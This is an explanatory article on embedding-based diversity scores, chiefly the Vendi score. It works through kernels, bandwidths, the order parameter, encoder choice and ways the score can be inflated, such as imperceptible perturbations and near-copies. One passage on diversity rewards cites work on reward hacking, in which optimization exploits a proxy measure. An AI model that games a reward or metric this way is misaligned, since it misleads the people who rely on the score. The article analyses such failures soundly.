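# How embedding-based diversity scores can be raised without real variety

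## How a diversity score is computed from embeddings

A diversity score measures how varied a set of items is. Researchers use these scores to compare image generators, choose training data and check whether a language model keeps giving the same answer in different words. Many current scores depend on an encoder, a trained model that turns an item, such as an image or a text, into a vector (a list of numbers). In these scores, two items count as different to the extent that their vectors differ.

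Suppose the set is ten photographs of one dog in different places, such as on a sofa, in the snow and at the beach. Someone who wanted different dogs would count one item, while someone who wanted different settings might count ten. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on teaching an image generator to draw one particular pet or object, reports figures that can be used to estimate the score of such a set. As a reference point, it gives the average similarity between real photographs of the same subject, across 30 subjects, nine of them pets or other live subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.774 with an encoder named DINO and 0.885 with another, CLIP.

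People read the Vendi score, a widely used diversity score, as a number of distinct items. If every pair of dog photographs had a similarity of 0.774, the score would be about 2.6. At a similarity of 0.885, it would be 1.75. Neither a person counting dogs nor a person counting settings would accept 2.6 as the answer.

### From items to a similarity matrix

The encoder first turns each item into a vector, called its embedding, which usually has several hundred or a few thousand coordinates. A function called a kernel then computes the similarity of each pair of embeddings, giving 1 for identical embeddings and lower values for less similar ones. For n items, these values form an n × n similarity matrix K, with ones on the diagonal because every item is identical to itself. A formula then reduces K to a single number.

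After the first step, the calculation uses only the embeddings. It therefore counts two pictures with the same embedding as one item, whatever they show, and treats pictures with different embeddings as partly distinct even if nobody can tell them apart.

The usual kernel is cosine similarity. For embeddings x and y,

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two embedding vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A common alternative, the Gaussian kernel, has a bandwidth setting that determines how far apart two embeddings must be to count as different.

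The procedure does not specify an encoder, and people often report scores from several. *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on varying a generator's images, reports Vendi scores with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and with DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Its main result instead uses a similarity measure that also takes a short text naming an aspect of the image, such as lighting or pose, because it is the only one of the three that measures variation in the aspect the user asked for.

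### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) takes the final step of the calculation from ecology. Ecologists compute the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each species' share of the animals, and take its exponential to get what they call the effective number of species. For n equally common species, the entropy is log n, so the effective number is n. If 90% of the animals belong to one species and 10% to another, the effective number is 1.38, because the second species is rare.

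Generated images come without species labels, so there are no shares to plug in. Friedman and Dieng replaced them with the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the matrix K/n:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues are easiest to picture with cosine similarity. Each embedding can be drawn as an arrow of length one from a common starting point, with a weight of 1/n, so the weights add up to 1. The eigenvalues divide that total among directions at right angles to each other. The first direction has the largest share any single direction can have, the second has the largest possible share of what remains, and so on. If ten items are identical, their arrows coincide, so one direction has the whole total and the score is 1. If the ten arrows are all at right angles, ten directions have a tenth each and the score is 10. Real sets fall in between, typically with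 one large share for what the items have in common and a tail of small shares for the ways they differ.

The eigenvalues can stand in for species shares because, like shares, they sum to 1 and are never negative. They sum to 1 because each of the n diagonal entries of K/n is 1/n, and the eigenvalues of a matrix always have the same sum as its diagonal. They are never negative as long as the kernel is positive semidefinite, which is always true of cosine similarity. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples.

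Two items are enough to see how the score behaves. If their similarity is s, then

$$\frac{K}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) scales the vector by (1+s)/2, and multiplying it by (1, −1) scales that vector by (1−s)/2. These two factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. The first corresponds to what the two items share, and the second to their difference. At s = 0.9 the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. At s = 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. At s = 0 both are 0.5, and the score is 2.

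The score gains 0.22 when the similarity drops from 1 to 0.9, but only 0.01 when it drops from 0.1 to 0. This is because the entropy formula is steepest where an eigenvalue is close to zero, which happens when the two items are near-copies. Making near-copies slightly less similar is therefore the easiest way to raise the score.

The same algebra applies to n items when every pair has similarity s. The vector of all ones has eigenvalue (1+(n−1)s)/n. Every nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero has eigenvalue (1−s)/n, and n−1 of these vectors are independent.

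| Similarity of every pair | 2 items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.35 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Across each row, the score grows with the number of items, although the items are no less alike. Each new item differs slightly from the common part in its own way, and these differences add up. Scores for sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. With cosine similarity, the score eventually stops growing because it cannot exceed the number of coordinates in the embedding, which was 2,048 for the image encoder that Friedman and Dieng used.

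For the dog photographs, n = 10 and s = 0.774, which gives one large eigenvalue of 0.797 and nine small ones of 0.023 each. The small eigenvalues add up to only about a fifth of the total but contribute about four-fifths of the entropy, so most of the score of 2.6 comes from them. The order q, a setting that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) added to the formula, determines how much such small eigenvalues contribute.

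The 2.6 needs some caution. Ruiz and colleagues typically had three to five photographs per subject rather than ten, and they reported an average over all subjects, most of them objects. *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025), also using 30 subjects, later reported lower similarities of 0.703 for DINO and 0.864 for CLIP, which would give ten photographs scores of about 3.2 and 1.9. The 2.6 also assumes that every pair is equally similar, which gives the highest possible score for a given average similarity because entropy is concave. Ten real photographs with an average similarity of 0.774 would therefore score at most 2.6, and less if some were near-duplicates.

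### Two other formulas

The Vendi score has many alternatives. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 embedding-based measures. Mean pairwise distance, the most common in work on text, is one minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs. The log-determinant is the logarithm of the determinant of K. It measures the volume that the embeddings span and falls to minus infinity if the set contains an exact duplicate.

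Mean pairwise distance is simple, but very different sets can have the same value. For example, a set might contain five copies of one picture and five copies of another, where the two pictures have similarity 0. The average similarity over all pairs is 0.44. A set of ten pictures in which every pair has similarity 0.44 has the same mean pairwise distance, but its Vendi score is 6, while the first set's is 2. Friedman and Dieng found a real example among programs that generate molecules. A hidden Markov model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, which are not visible in the average.

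That is a good reason to prefer the Vendi score when the concern is duplicates. The same example is less reassuring when the concern is inflated scores. Ten pictures that differ slightly in ten separate ways score three times as high as two pictures with nothing in common, and whether that ranking is right depends on whether the ten small differences matter.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists and policy researchers use the word "diversity" and found that it covers three properties. Variety is the number of types present. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over those types. Disparity is how different the types are from one another. Increasing any one of them increases diversity if the other two stay fixed, but none is sufficient alone.

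In one of Stirling's examples, twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, although a plain count of species favours the beetles. In another, an energy supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. Stirling also argued that disparity has to come first, because nobody can count types or compare their shares until somebody has decided which differences separate one type from another. In a score built on embeddings, the encoder and the kernel determine which differences count, and the person running the calculation may never have thought about that choice.

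The Vendi score combines all three properties into one number, so it can't be used to tell poor balance from low disparity. A set of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with similarity 0 between the two types, has poor balance but complete disparity. It scores 1.38, the same as the two species above. Two single items with a similarity of 0.8 also score 1.38, because their eigenvalues are also 0.9 and 0.1, even though they are perfectly balanced and have low disparity.

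Su and colleagues tested whether any of the measures responds to only one property, and found that none does. They built series of five datasets with 10,000 items each. Within a series, they varied one property, such as the number of categories from 10 to 50, and held the other two fixed. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly, using both artificial vectors and sentences from Wikipedia. Datasets that differed in disparity were the hardest to rank. On the Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score reached an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on those sentences than on the artificial vectors, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all.

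A correlation of 0.77 is respectable for choosing between two collections of text, but it comes from datasets that differ in large steps. The benchmark also tests only the order of the scores, so it doesn't support reading a particular score as a count of distinct things.

### Score inflation

Score inflation is a rise in a diversity score without a rise in the variety that the intended judges recognise. The intended judges are the people whose idea of variety the score should track. For the dog photographs, this might be a customer who asked for pictures of different dogs. A high score alone doesn't prove inflation, because someone also has to specify what the variety was for.

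Changes that people do not notice, called imperceptible perturbations, can inflate the score by moving an item's embedding. One example is a faint pattern spread over the pixels of a photograph. Ten copies of one picture score 1. If adding a different pattern to each copy brought the similarity of every pair down to 0.5, the score would rise to 5.35, although the ten pictures would still look the same to a viewer.

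Viewers can also miss intended differences between images that no one has tampered with. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) prepared sets of eight images that were meant to show eight variants. In a set of chairs, every annotator counted only three or four types. The prompts had probably asked for different materials, such as metal, iron and aluminium, and the chairs came out looking alike. Here the researchers' own labels overstated the variety, but an encoder that separated iron from aluminium would make the same mistake.

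The other source of inflation is change that people can see but do not value. A nuisance feature is a property that moves the embedding but that the user does not count as variety, such as the background of a picture or the length of a text. In the dog photographs, the background is a nuisance feature for anyone who wanted different dogs. Albuquerque and colleagues cite the same situation, a changing background behind an unchanging animal, as one where features from the Inception image classifier fail to identify diversity.

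Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph. They used a kernel that measures overlap in words and short phrases instead of a learned encoder. The average score was 4.88 out of a possible 5, which they interpret as five almost completely dissimilar captions. That is a fair description of the wording, but all five captions describe one photograph, so a reader interested in content would hardly count five different things. Friedman and Dieng do warn that the score depends on the choice of similarity function. They also recommend reporting a measure of quality next to it, because random noise can score high.

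Human judges are a less reliable reference than the definition of inflation might suggest. Albuquerque and colleagues asked people which of two sets of images was more diverse. For sets of four images, the answers matched the expected one 30.0% of the time when the question did not say in what respect the images should differ, and 82.5% when it did. For sets of eight, the figures were 26.7% and 53.3%, and asking people to count the variants first raised the 53.3% to 77.9%.

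The expected answers assumed one axis of variation, the named respect in which items are meant to differ, and counted a set as uniform if it varied only in other respects. People who had not been told the axis could therefore give a sensible answer that was marked wrong, so the low figures do not show that people are bad at seeing variety. The experiment shows that "the variety that judges recognise" has a definite meaning only once the judges know the axis.

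All of these cases concern a set that already exists. A laboratory might score images from two generators and find that differences in background raise both scores. This measurement error may do little harm if it affects both generators about equally. Comparing the scores with human judgments of similar images would give a fair idea of the error's size.

When the score is used as a diversity reward, meaning that a generator is trained to raise it or a search procedure uses it to select outputs, optimization favors whatever raises it most easily. Errors that were rare in ordinary images can then become the most rewarded outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) illustrates the general pattern with traffic. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, which makes it a plausible proxy for the real goal, but a policy optimized for average speed did worse on that goal than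 typical human drivers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this happens with learned evaluators because strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that were poorly represented in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the gap between a stand-in measure and the real goal widens as optimization pressure grows, and that this gap is a property of the measure, whatever the optimizer's intent. For the Vendi score, good agreement with human judges on ordinary photographs supports using it to compare such photographs, but is much weaker evidence that it will work on pictures from a generator trained for thousands of steps to raise the score.

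## How the kernel decides which differences count

With the encoder and the items fixed, the choice of kernel alone can move a Vendi score from almost 1 to almost n. Take ten points, each at distance 1 from the other nine. The Gaussian kernel gives two points at distance d the similarity

$$k(d)=\exp\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where σ is the bandwidth. Three bandwidths give three very different scores for these points.

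| Bandwidth σ | Similarity of every pair | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 5.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 9.999 |

The similarity depends only on the ratio d/σ, so shrinking the bandwidth has the same effect as moving the points apart. Suppose the ten points are copies of one photograph with a little noise added to each, and their embeddings are 0.01 apart instead of 1. At σ = 0.003, their similarities are again 0.004 and the score is again 9.999. As long as no two embeddings are exactly equal, a small enough bandwidth brings the score arbitrarily close to its maximum. A very large bandwidth brings the score of any set down to about 1.

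A Gaussian kernel with a suitable bandwidth can ignore small differences, but not differences of a chosen kind, such as lighting. If a change of breed and a change of lighting move a dog photograph's embedding equally far, both changes lower the similarity by the same amount at every bandwidth.

### Cosine and Gaussian kernels

Cosine similarity has no bandwidth to adjust, which removes one way to inflate a score. With it, ten near-copies with a similarity of 0.99 for every pair score 1.07. The Gaussian kernel can give the same embeddings almost any score, depending on its bandwidth σ. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2(1 − s), where s is their cosine similarity, so their Gaussian similarity is exp(−(1 − s)/σ²). For the ten near-copies, σ = 0.1 gives a score of 6.91 and σ = 0.03 gives 10.00.

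The ceiling that the number of coordinates puts on a cosine score follows from the way K is built. Scale every embedding to length 1 and stack the n embeddings as the rows of a matrix Φ with d columns, one for each coordinate. The matrix whose eigenvalues go into the score is then

$$\frac{K}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\Phi\Phi^{\top}$$

Reversing the order of multiplication gives ΦᵀΦ/n, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues but only d rows and d columns. This matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed d. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2025) used a version of DINOv2 with d = 768.

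The Gaussian kernel has no such ceiling, because n different embeddings always give n nonzero eigenvalues. Ospanov and Farnia computed both scores for growing samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The cosine score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images. The Gaussian score was still rising at 20,000, roughly the point where the calculation becomes impractical.

The ceiling of 768 is little help with the sets that people usually inspect by eye, because a set of 100 images can't score above 100 anyway.

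There is also a good argument for the Gaussian kernel. When Ospanov and Farnia generated images with StyleGAN-XL and gradually raised a setting that makes its output more varied, the cosine score stayed relatively constant. They recommend the Gaussian kernel for such cases because users can adjust how strongly the score responds by changing the bandwidth. This helps someone who already knows the images are becoming more varied, but a more responsive score also responds more to jitter.

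### Why a bandwidth does not carry over to another encoder

Ospanov and Farnia used very different bandwidths for different encoders. For each bandwidth σ, the last column gives the distance at which two items have a similarity of 0.5, which is 1.18σ.

| Encoder | Items | Bandwidth σ | Distance for similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 30, 35 or 40 | 35 to 47 |
| CLIP | images | 5 | 5.9 |
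| I3D | video | 4 | 4.7 |
| SwAV | images | 1 | 1.2 |
| text-embedding-3-large | text | 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The bandwidths differ this much because each encoder's embeddings have their own typical length and spread, so a distance of 1 means different things in different encoders. Suppose ten images have DINOv2 embeddings that all lie 13.8 apart. At σ = 30 they score 1.65, but with the CLIP bandwidth of 5 they score 9.98. A bandwidth that is too large hides real variety. Embeddings of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so at σ = 30 their similarity never falls below 0.997, and even two opposite embeddings score only 1.01.

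Reports need to give the bandwidth with the score, even when they use only one encoder. Ospanov and Farnia used bandwidths of both 30 and 40 with DINOv2 for StyleGAN-XL images. If every pair in a set of ten embeddings has a similarity of 0.5 at a bandwidth of 30, the set scores 5.35 at that bandwidth but 3.46 at 40.

For the experiments with Gaussian kernels, they reused the bandwidths that earlier papers had chosen for the same datasets. They say they want a bandwidth at which the score separates the groups that are really in the data. This is workable for a test collection with known classes, such as their paragraphs about 100 countries. But a user who scores the output of a new generator doesn't know the number of real groups and wants to learn it from the score.

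Their own guidance shows how uncertain the choice of bandwidth is. In an appendix, they warn that bandwidths of 20 and 30 on ImageNet make the kernel treat redundant images as distinct, which artificially inflates the number of clusters. Yet they use a bandwidth of 30 in their main ImageNet example of a score that does not level off. Some of that score's growth may come from redundant images that the kernel counted as distinct.

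A common practice with Gaussian kernels is to set σ to the median distance between the items in the set. This works across encoders with different distance scales, because multiplying every distance by the same number multiplies σ too. But the score then no longer reflects how large the distances are overall, which is the most important information for measuring diversity. Ten points that are all the same distance apart score 4.17 whether they represent ten different animals or ten copies of one photograph with slight noise added.

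### The order q

The order q, which sets the weight of small eigenvalues, enters the formula as an exponent. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng define the score of order q as

$$\text{VS}_q=\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

where the sum covers the nonzero eigenvalues. The ordinary Vendi score is the limit as q approaches 1. As q goes to infinity, the score approaches one divided by the largest eigenvalue.

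If two items have a similarity of 0.99, their normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.995 and 0.005. At order 0 every nonzero eigenvalue contributes 1, so the score is the rank of the matrix, which is 2. The score would still be 2 at a similarity of 0.999999, and drops to 1 only if the embeddings are identical. So with a Gaussian kernel, order 0 counts distinct embeddings. Pasarkar and Dieng themselves call order 0 uninformative.

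| Order q | Two items, similarity 0.99 | Ten items, every similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 8.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| ∞ | 1.005 | 1.10 |

Low orders give tiny differences a large weight because raising a small eigenvalue to a small power makes it much larger. The eigenvalue 0.005 becomes 0.59 when raised to the power 0.1, but 0.000025 when squared. At order 0.1, the slight difference between two near-copies therefore adds more than half as much to the sum as everything they have in common.

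High orders avoid this, but they give little or no weight to kinds that are real but rare. Suppose 91 of 100 pictures show the same cat and the other nine show nine completely different subjects. There are ten kinds of picture, but the order-2 score is 1.21 and the infinite-order score is 1.10.

The ten items in the last column of the table have the same figures. Both sets have one eigenvalue of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, so their scores are equal at every order q. The nine small eigenvalues come from rare subjects in one set and from slight differences between near-copies in the other. Changing q therefore can't give the rare subjects more weight than the slight differences.

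Descriptions of the order usually mention only rarity. For instance, Nguyen and Dieng (2025) write in *Vendi Information Gain* that low orders are more sensitive to rare features and high orders prioritize common ones. This is accurate when items of different kinds have similarity 0 and items of the same kind have similarity 1. Embeddings of photographs rarely behave that way, since even two photographs of the same dog differ a little.

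An experiment by Pasarkar and Dieng shows how slight differences can mask a rare kind. They simulated alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that takes one particular shape in about 1% of samples, and compared the scores of 20,000 samples with and without that shape. Removing it changed the scores of order 0.5 and 1 noticeably, though only by a few percent, and hardly changed the scores of very low and infinite order. The infinite-order score depends only on the largest eigenvalue, so a rare shape would be expected to have little effect on it. Pasarkar and Dieng suggest that low-order scores, which were supposed to be sensitive to rare kinds, are so only when there is little variation within the common kinds, which was not the case here.

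Pasarkar and Dieng nevertheless recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, alongside a measure of image quality. Ten items with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 score 8.23 at order 0.1 and 3.44 at order 0.5. The advice makes sense if the kernel gives items of the same kind a similarity very close to 1. With ordinary image embeddings, these orders make the score easier to inflate than the standard order of 1 does. Pasarkar and Dieng list the choice of kernel, and how it interacts with the order, as an open problem.

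They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorized training images. Their evidence is that image generators with high infinite-order scores also showed more signs of memorization. But duplicates lower this score by enlarging the largest eigenvalue. Ten identical pictures, for example, get the minimum score of 1. The high-scoring generators may well have memorized more, but a high score is hard to read as a sign of duplicates in their output.

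### Order 2, truncation and sample size

The score of order 2 has a name of its own, the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, and a simpler formula:

$$\text{RKE}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}$$

This score is one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each item paired with itself. It can be computed without eigenvalues, and Ospanov and Farnia proved that it converges as the sample grows, for any kernel. They did not find this convergence for the ordinary score with a Gaussian kernel, and the difference can reverse which of two generators scores higher.

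They scored images that DALL-E 3 and SDXL generated from MSCOCO captions. With 2,000 images from each, the ordinary score was 239.9 for DALL-E 3 and 187.2 for SDXL. With 6,000 each, it was 357.2 and 264.8. DALL-E 3 scored higher both times, but comparing 2,000 of its images with 6,000 from SDXL would make SDXL look more diverse (239.9 against 264.8). The order-2 score was about 13.5 for DALL-E 3 and 10.7 for SDXL at every sample size, so unequal samples would not change the ranking.

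In the same measurements, the "effective number" of distinct images in one set of 8,000 DALL-E 3 images was 392 at order 1 and 13.6 at order 2. These scores should therefore not be read as counts.

Ospanov and Farnia proposed the truncated Vendi score to make the order-1 Vendi score more stable. It keeps the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them. The score can't exceed t, and they proved that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate it. In their main experiments, t was 10,000.

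Truncation does much less to limit inflation from slight differences. If a set has no more than t items, truncation discards nothing and the score stays the same. A t of 10,000 therefore has no effect on a hundred near-copies. It also doesn't fix the unequal comparison above, where the truncated scores were 239.9 for DALL-E 3 and 258.2 for SDXL. A much smaller t would limit inflation, but it would also limit how many real kinds the score could reflect.

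### Leinster and Cobbold's measure

The order q comes from ecology, where it sets the weight of rare species in a family of measures called Hill numbers. Hill numbers treat all species as completely different. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) extended them to account for similarity between species, eleven years before the Vendi score and by a different method.

Their formula has two inputs besides q. One is the list of shares p₁, …, p_S of the S species. The other is a matrix Z, whose entry Z_ij is the similarity of species i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The diversity of order q is

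$${}^qD^Z=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}},\qquad (Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

The quantity (Zp)_i is the average similarity between species i and an animal picked at random from the community. Leinster and Cobbold call it the ordinariness of the species. A species is ordinary if it or similar species are common. The formula takes a kind of average of ordinariness over the community and inverts it, so a community of unusual species has high diversity.

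The user has to supply the similarity matrix Z, which might come from DNA, a family tree or a list of traits. For traits, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) suggests measuring similarity as the proportion of traits that two species either both have or both lack. If the user starts from distances instead, Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting each distance d to a similarity exp(−ud). The user must also choose the constant u, which acts as a bandwidth.

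The choice of similarity matrix Z can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold show this with counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If all species count as completely different, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. When they give species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse at every order above about 1, because 142 of the 196 butterflies in the canopy belong to a single genus.

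Calculated from Leinster and Cobbold's counts at order 2, the canopy's diversity falls from 3.68 to 2.43 and the understorey's from 3.21 to 2.84 when species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5. They admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but at this order any similarity above 0.2 within a genus makes the understorey the more diverse of the two, so the decision to count a shared genus as a similarity at all matters most here.

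They expected the objection that this makes diversity too subjective, and accept that it is subjective. They give the example of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium*. Any two strains look almost identical when compared over the whole genome. But a researcher who wants to know how differently the strains appear to the immune system should compare only the part of the genome that affects this, and will find much more diversity.

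Changing the order can also reverse a ranking. On a Caribbean reef, surveyors found three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996, so diversity fell at order 0. But the corals were more evenly spread across species, and diversity rose by the equivalent of two to three species at every order from 1 upward. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting diversity at all orders, which they call a diversity profile, instead of reporting one number.

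Leinster and Cobbold's measure differs from the Vendi score, and the two can disagree sharply about slight differences. If n equally common items all have similarity s to each other, every item is equally ordinary, so the measure equals n/(1 + (n − 1)s) at every order. With a similarity of 0.5, ten items score 1.82, compared with a standard Vendi score of 5.35. Adding more items of the same kind barely raises the result, because it always stays below 1/s. A hundred items score 1.98, while their Vendi score is 19.4.

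This makes the older measure much harder to inflate by adding near-copies, but it also limits how high the score can go. With an encoder that gives even unrelated pictures a similarity of 0.5, no set of pictures could reach 2. At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's measure also depends only on the average similarity of two randomly drawn items. It therefore ranks sets of equal size exactly as mean pairwise distance does, and it misses the same duplicates.

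A small bandwidth inflates both measures. As *Spread* (2012) points out, Leinster and Cobbold's formula reduces to the ordinary Hill number when all the points are infinitely far apart. Shrinking the bandwidth toward zero has the same effect, so ten jittered copies of one photograph count as ten species.

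## How the same set scores under different encoders

Human essays score as either about as varied as essays by language models or about twice as varied, depending on the encoder. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics in *emb-diversity*, a paper about a software tool for calculating diversity scores. They used a semantic encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and a style encoder, trained to represent how a text is written regardless of its subject.

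| Measure | Semantic encoder, people | Semantic encoder, models | Style encoder, people | Style encoder, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

With the semantic encoder, the human essays have a 6% higher Vendi score than the models' essays, and the mean pairwise distances are practically equal. With the style encoder, the human essays score more than twice as high.

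Both results can be right. People and models wrote on the same topics, so their content scores would be expected to be similar. Those scores don't show that models would cover as many topics as people if both chose their own. The topics constrained style less, and the models' essays were nearly uniform in style, with a score not far above the minimum of 1.

The gap between 83.8 and 89.0 looks small beside other differences between scores in the same paper. A thousand lines of news text scored 90.1 with the tool's semantic encoder. When Su and colleagues mixed in abstracts of scientific papers and kept the total at a thousand lines, the score rose to 137.6, and with two further kinds of text it reached 202.7. The comparison is rough because the essays differ from these lines in number and length.

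### Comparisons within one encoder and across encoders

Readers can compare 89.0 with 83.8 in the table, or 3.3 with 1.57, because each pair comes from one encoder and from groups of about the same size. Su and colleagues state that scores are not comparable across the two encoders, so the gap between 89.0 and 3.3 does not mean that human essays vary 27 times as much in content as in style.

The two encoders score similarity on different scales. The average similarity of two human essays was 0.175 with the semantic encoder and 0.652 with the style encoder. A style similarity of 0.652 could be close to the lowest that any two writers reach, or it could be unremarkable. Finding out would require scoring reference texts, such as essays that readers agree differ greatly in style.

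High average similarity explains only part of the low style score. If every pair of the 800 human essays had a similarity of 0.652, the set would score about 19. The actual score of 3.3 suggests that the essays differ in style mostly along a few directions, while their content differs along many more.

Ratios between diversity scores depend on the formula, so they don't make up for the scores' lack of a unit. The human essays are more diverse in style than the models' essays by both formulas, but the ratio is 2.1 by Vendi score and 3.9 by mean pairwise distance, even though both are computed from the same embeddings.

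Su and colleagues also scored sound recordings. From a collection in which every speaker reads the same sentences, they assembled four sets of 327 recordings. Each set contained every sentence once, divided among two, three, four or five speakers. With an encoder that represents a speaker's voice, the Vendi scores were 12.6, 20.7, 24.8 and 26.5. A text encoder run on the transcripts would give all four sets the same score, because the words are the same. The voice encoder's scores rise with the number of speakers but far exceed it. The two-speaker set scores 12.6, so the embeddings must also differ a good deal between recordings of the same person.

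In this software, a user can ask for "semantics" or "style" by name, and the program picks a default encoder for that axis. This is convenient and better than a single unlabelled score. But the name describes what the encoder's developers aimed for, and the user still has to check whether the encoder achieves it on their own texts. One of the nine researchers who tried the first release complained that the documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference between two datasets was meaningful. Su and colleagues then added a section on interpreting the scores.

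### Rankings that change with the similarity function

In the essay comparison, people scored higher with both encoders, though by different amounts. Friedman and Dieng had already published cases in which the order changes. They scored images from generators trained on four collections of photographs, using 50,000 images per generator. They computed one set of scores from the Inception classifier's features. For the other, they shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and computed the cosine similarity of the raw pixel values. Pixel values are not a learned encoder, but the rest of the calculation was the same. The scores for two of the collections, bedrooms and cats, were as follows.

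| Images from | Bedrooms, Inception | Bedrooms, pixels | Cats, Inception | Cats, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 8.99 | 3.10 | 15.12 | 4.58 |
| StyleGAN (StyleGAN2 for cats) | 8.76 | 3.09 | 13.55 | 4.53 |
| ADM | 7.97 | 3.27 | 13.09 | 4.81 |
| RQ-VT | 8.48 | 3.67 | 14.91 | 5.83 |

For bedrooms, StyleGAN is the most diverse of the three generators by Inception features and the least diverse by pixels. Its pixel score is only slightly below ADM's but further below RQ-VT's.

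One of the paper's general conclusions also depends on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng note that no generator matched the diversity of the photographs it was trained on. This holds for all twelve combinations of generator and collection with Inception features, but with pixels the generated images score higher than the photographs in five of the twelve, including four of the six in the table.

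The order of the collections changes too. By Inception features, ImageNet, which covers a wide range of objects, scores 43.93 and the cat photographs score 15.12. By pixels, the cats are slightly ahead, at 4.58 against 4.43. When Friedman and Dieng looked at the main directions of difference among the cat pictures, the pixel directions corresponded to lightness, darkness and colour, and the Inception directions to particular breeds. ImageNet's subjects are clearly more varied than cats, but someone choosing pictures for their range of colour might reasonably prefer the pixel score.

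Friedman and Dieng found a similar reversal in text. They took samples of 500 Amazon reviews for each star rating and scored them first by overlap in words and phrases, then with a sentence encoder called SimCSE. Five-star reviews were the most diverse group by word overlap and the least diverse by SimCSE. They suggest that SimCSE may represent reviews with the same strong sentiment as similar. If so, it would be a poor way for a shop to choose reviews that describe varied customer experiences, since two delighted customers may be delighted about different things.

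Other results in the paper held when the similarity function changed. Among sentences from several genres, those from the magazine *Slate* scored as most diverse under both functions. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, pictures of men scored as more diverse than pictures of women under almost every function. When measures as different as pixels and Inception features agree, they provide better evidence than either does alone.

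### Checking two similarity functions against a judge

A reversal shows that the similarity function matters, but deciding which ranking is right requires an independent judgement. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) supplied such judgements for sets of four short sentences in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. They gave language models a few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and asked for sensible sentences that used all of them. They then altered the sets to change their variety or quality, for example by replacing two of the four sentences with paraphrases of the other two, or by shuffling the words within each sentence.

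The average Vendi scores for the sentences from GPT-4-turbo, out of a possible 4, were as follows.

| Set of four sentences | Word overlap | SimCSE embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote them | 3.79 | 2.01 |
| Two sentences and a paraphrase of each | 3.62 | 1.60 |
| Original sentences with their words shuffled | 3.89 | 2.04 |

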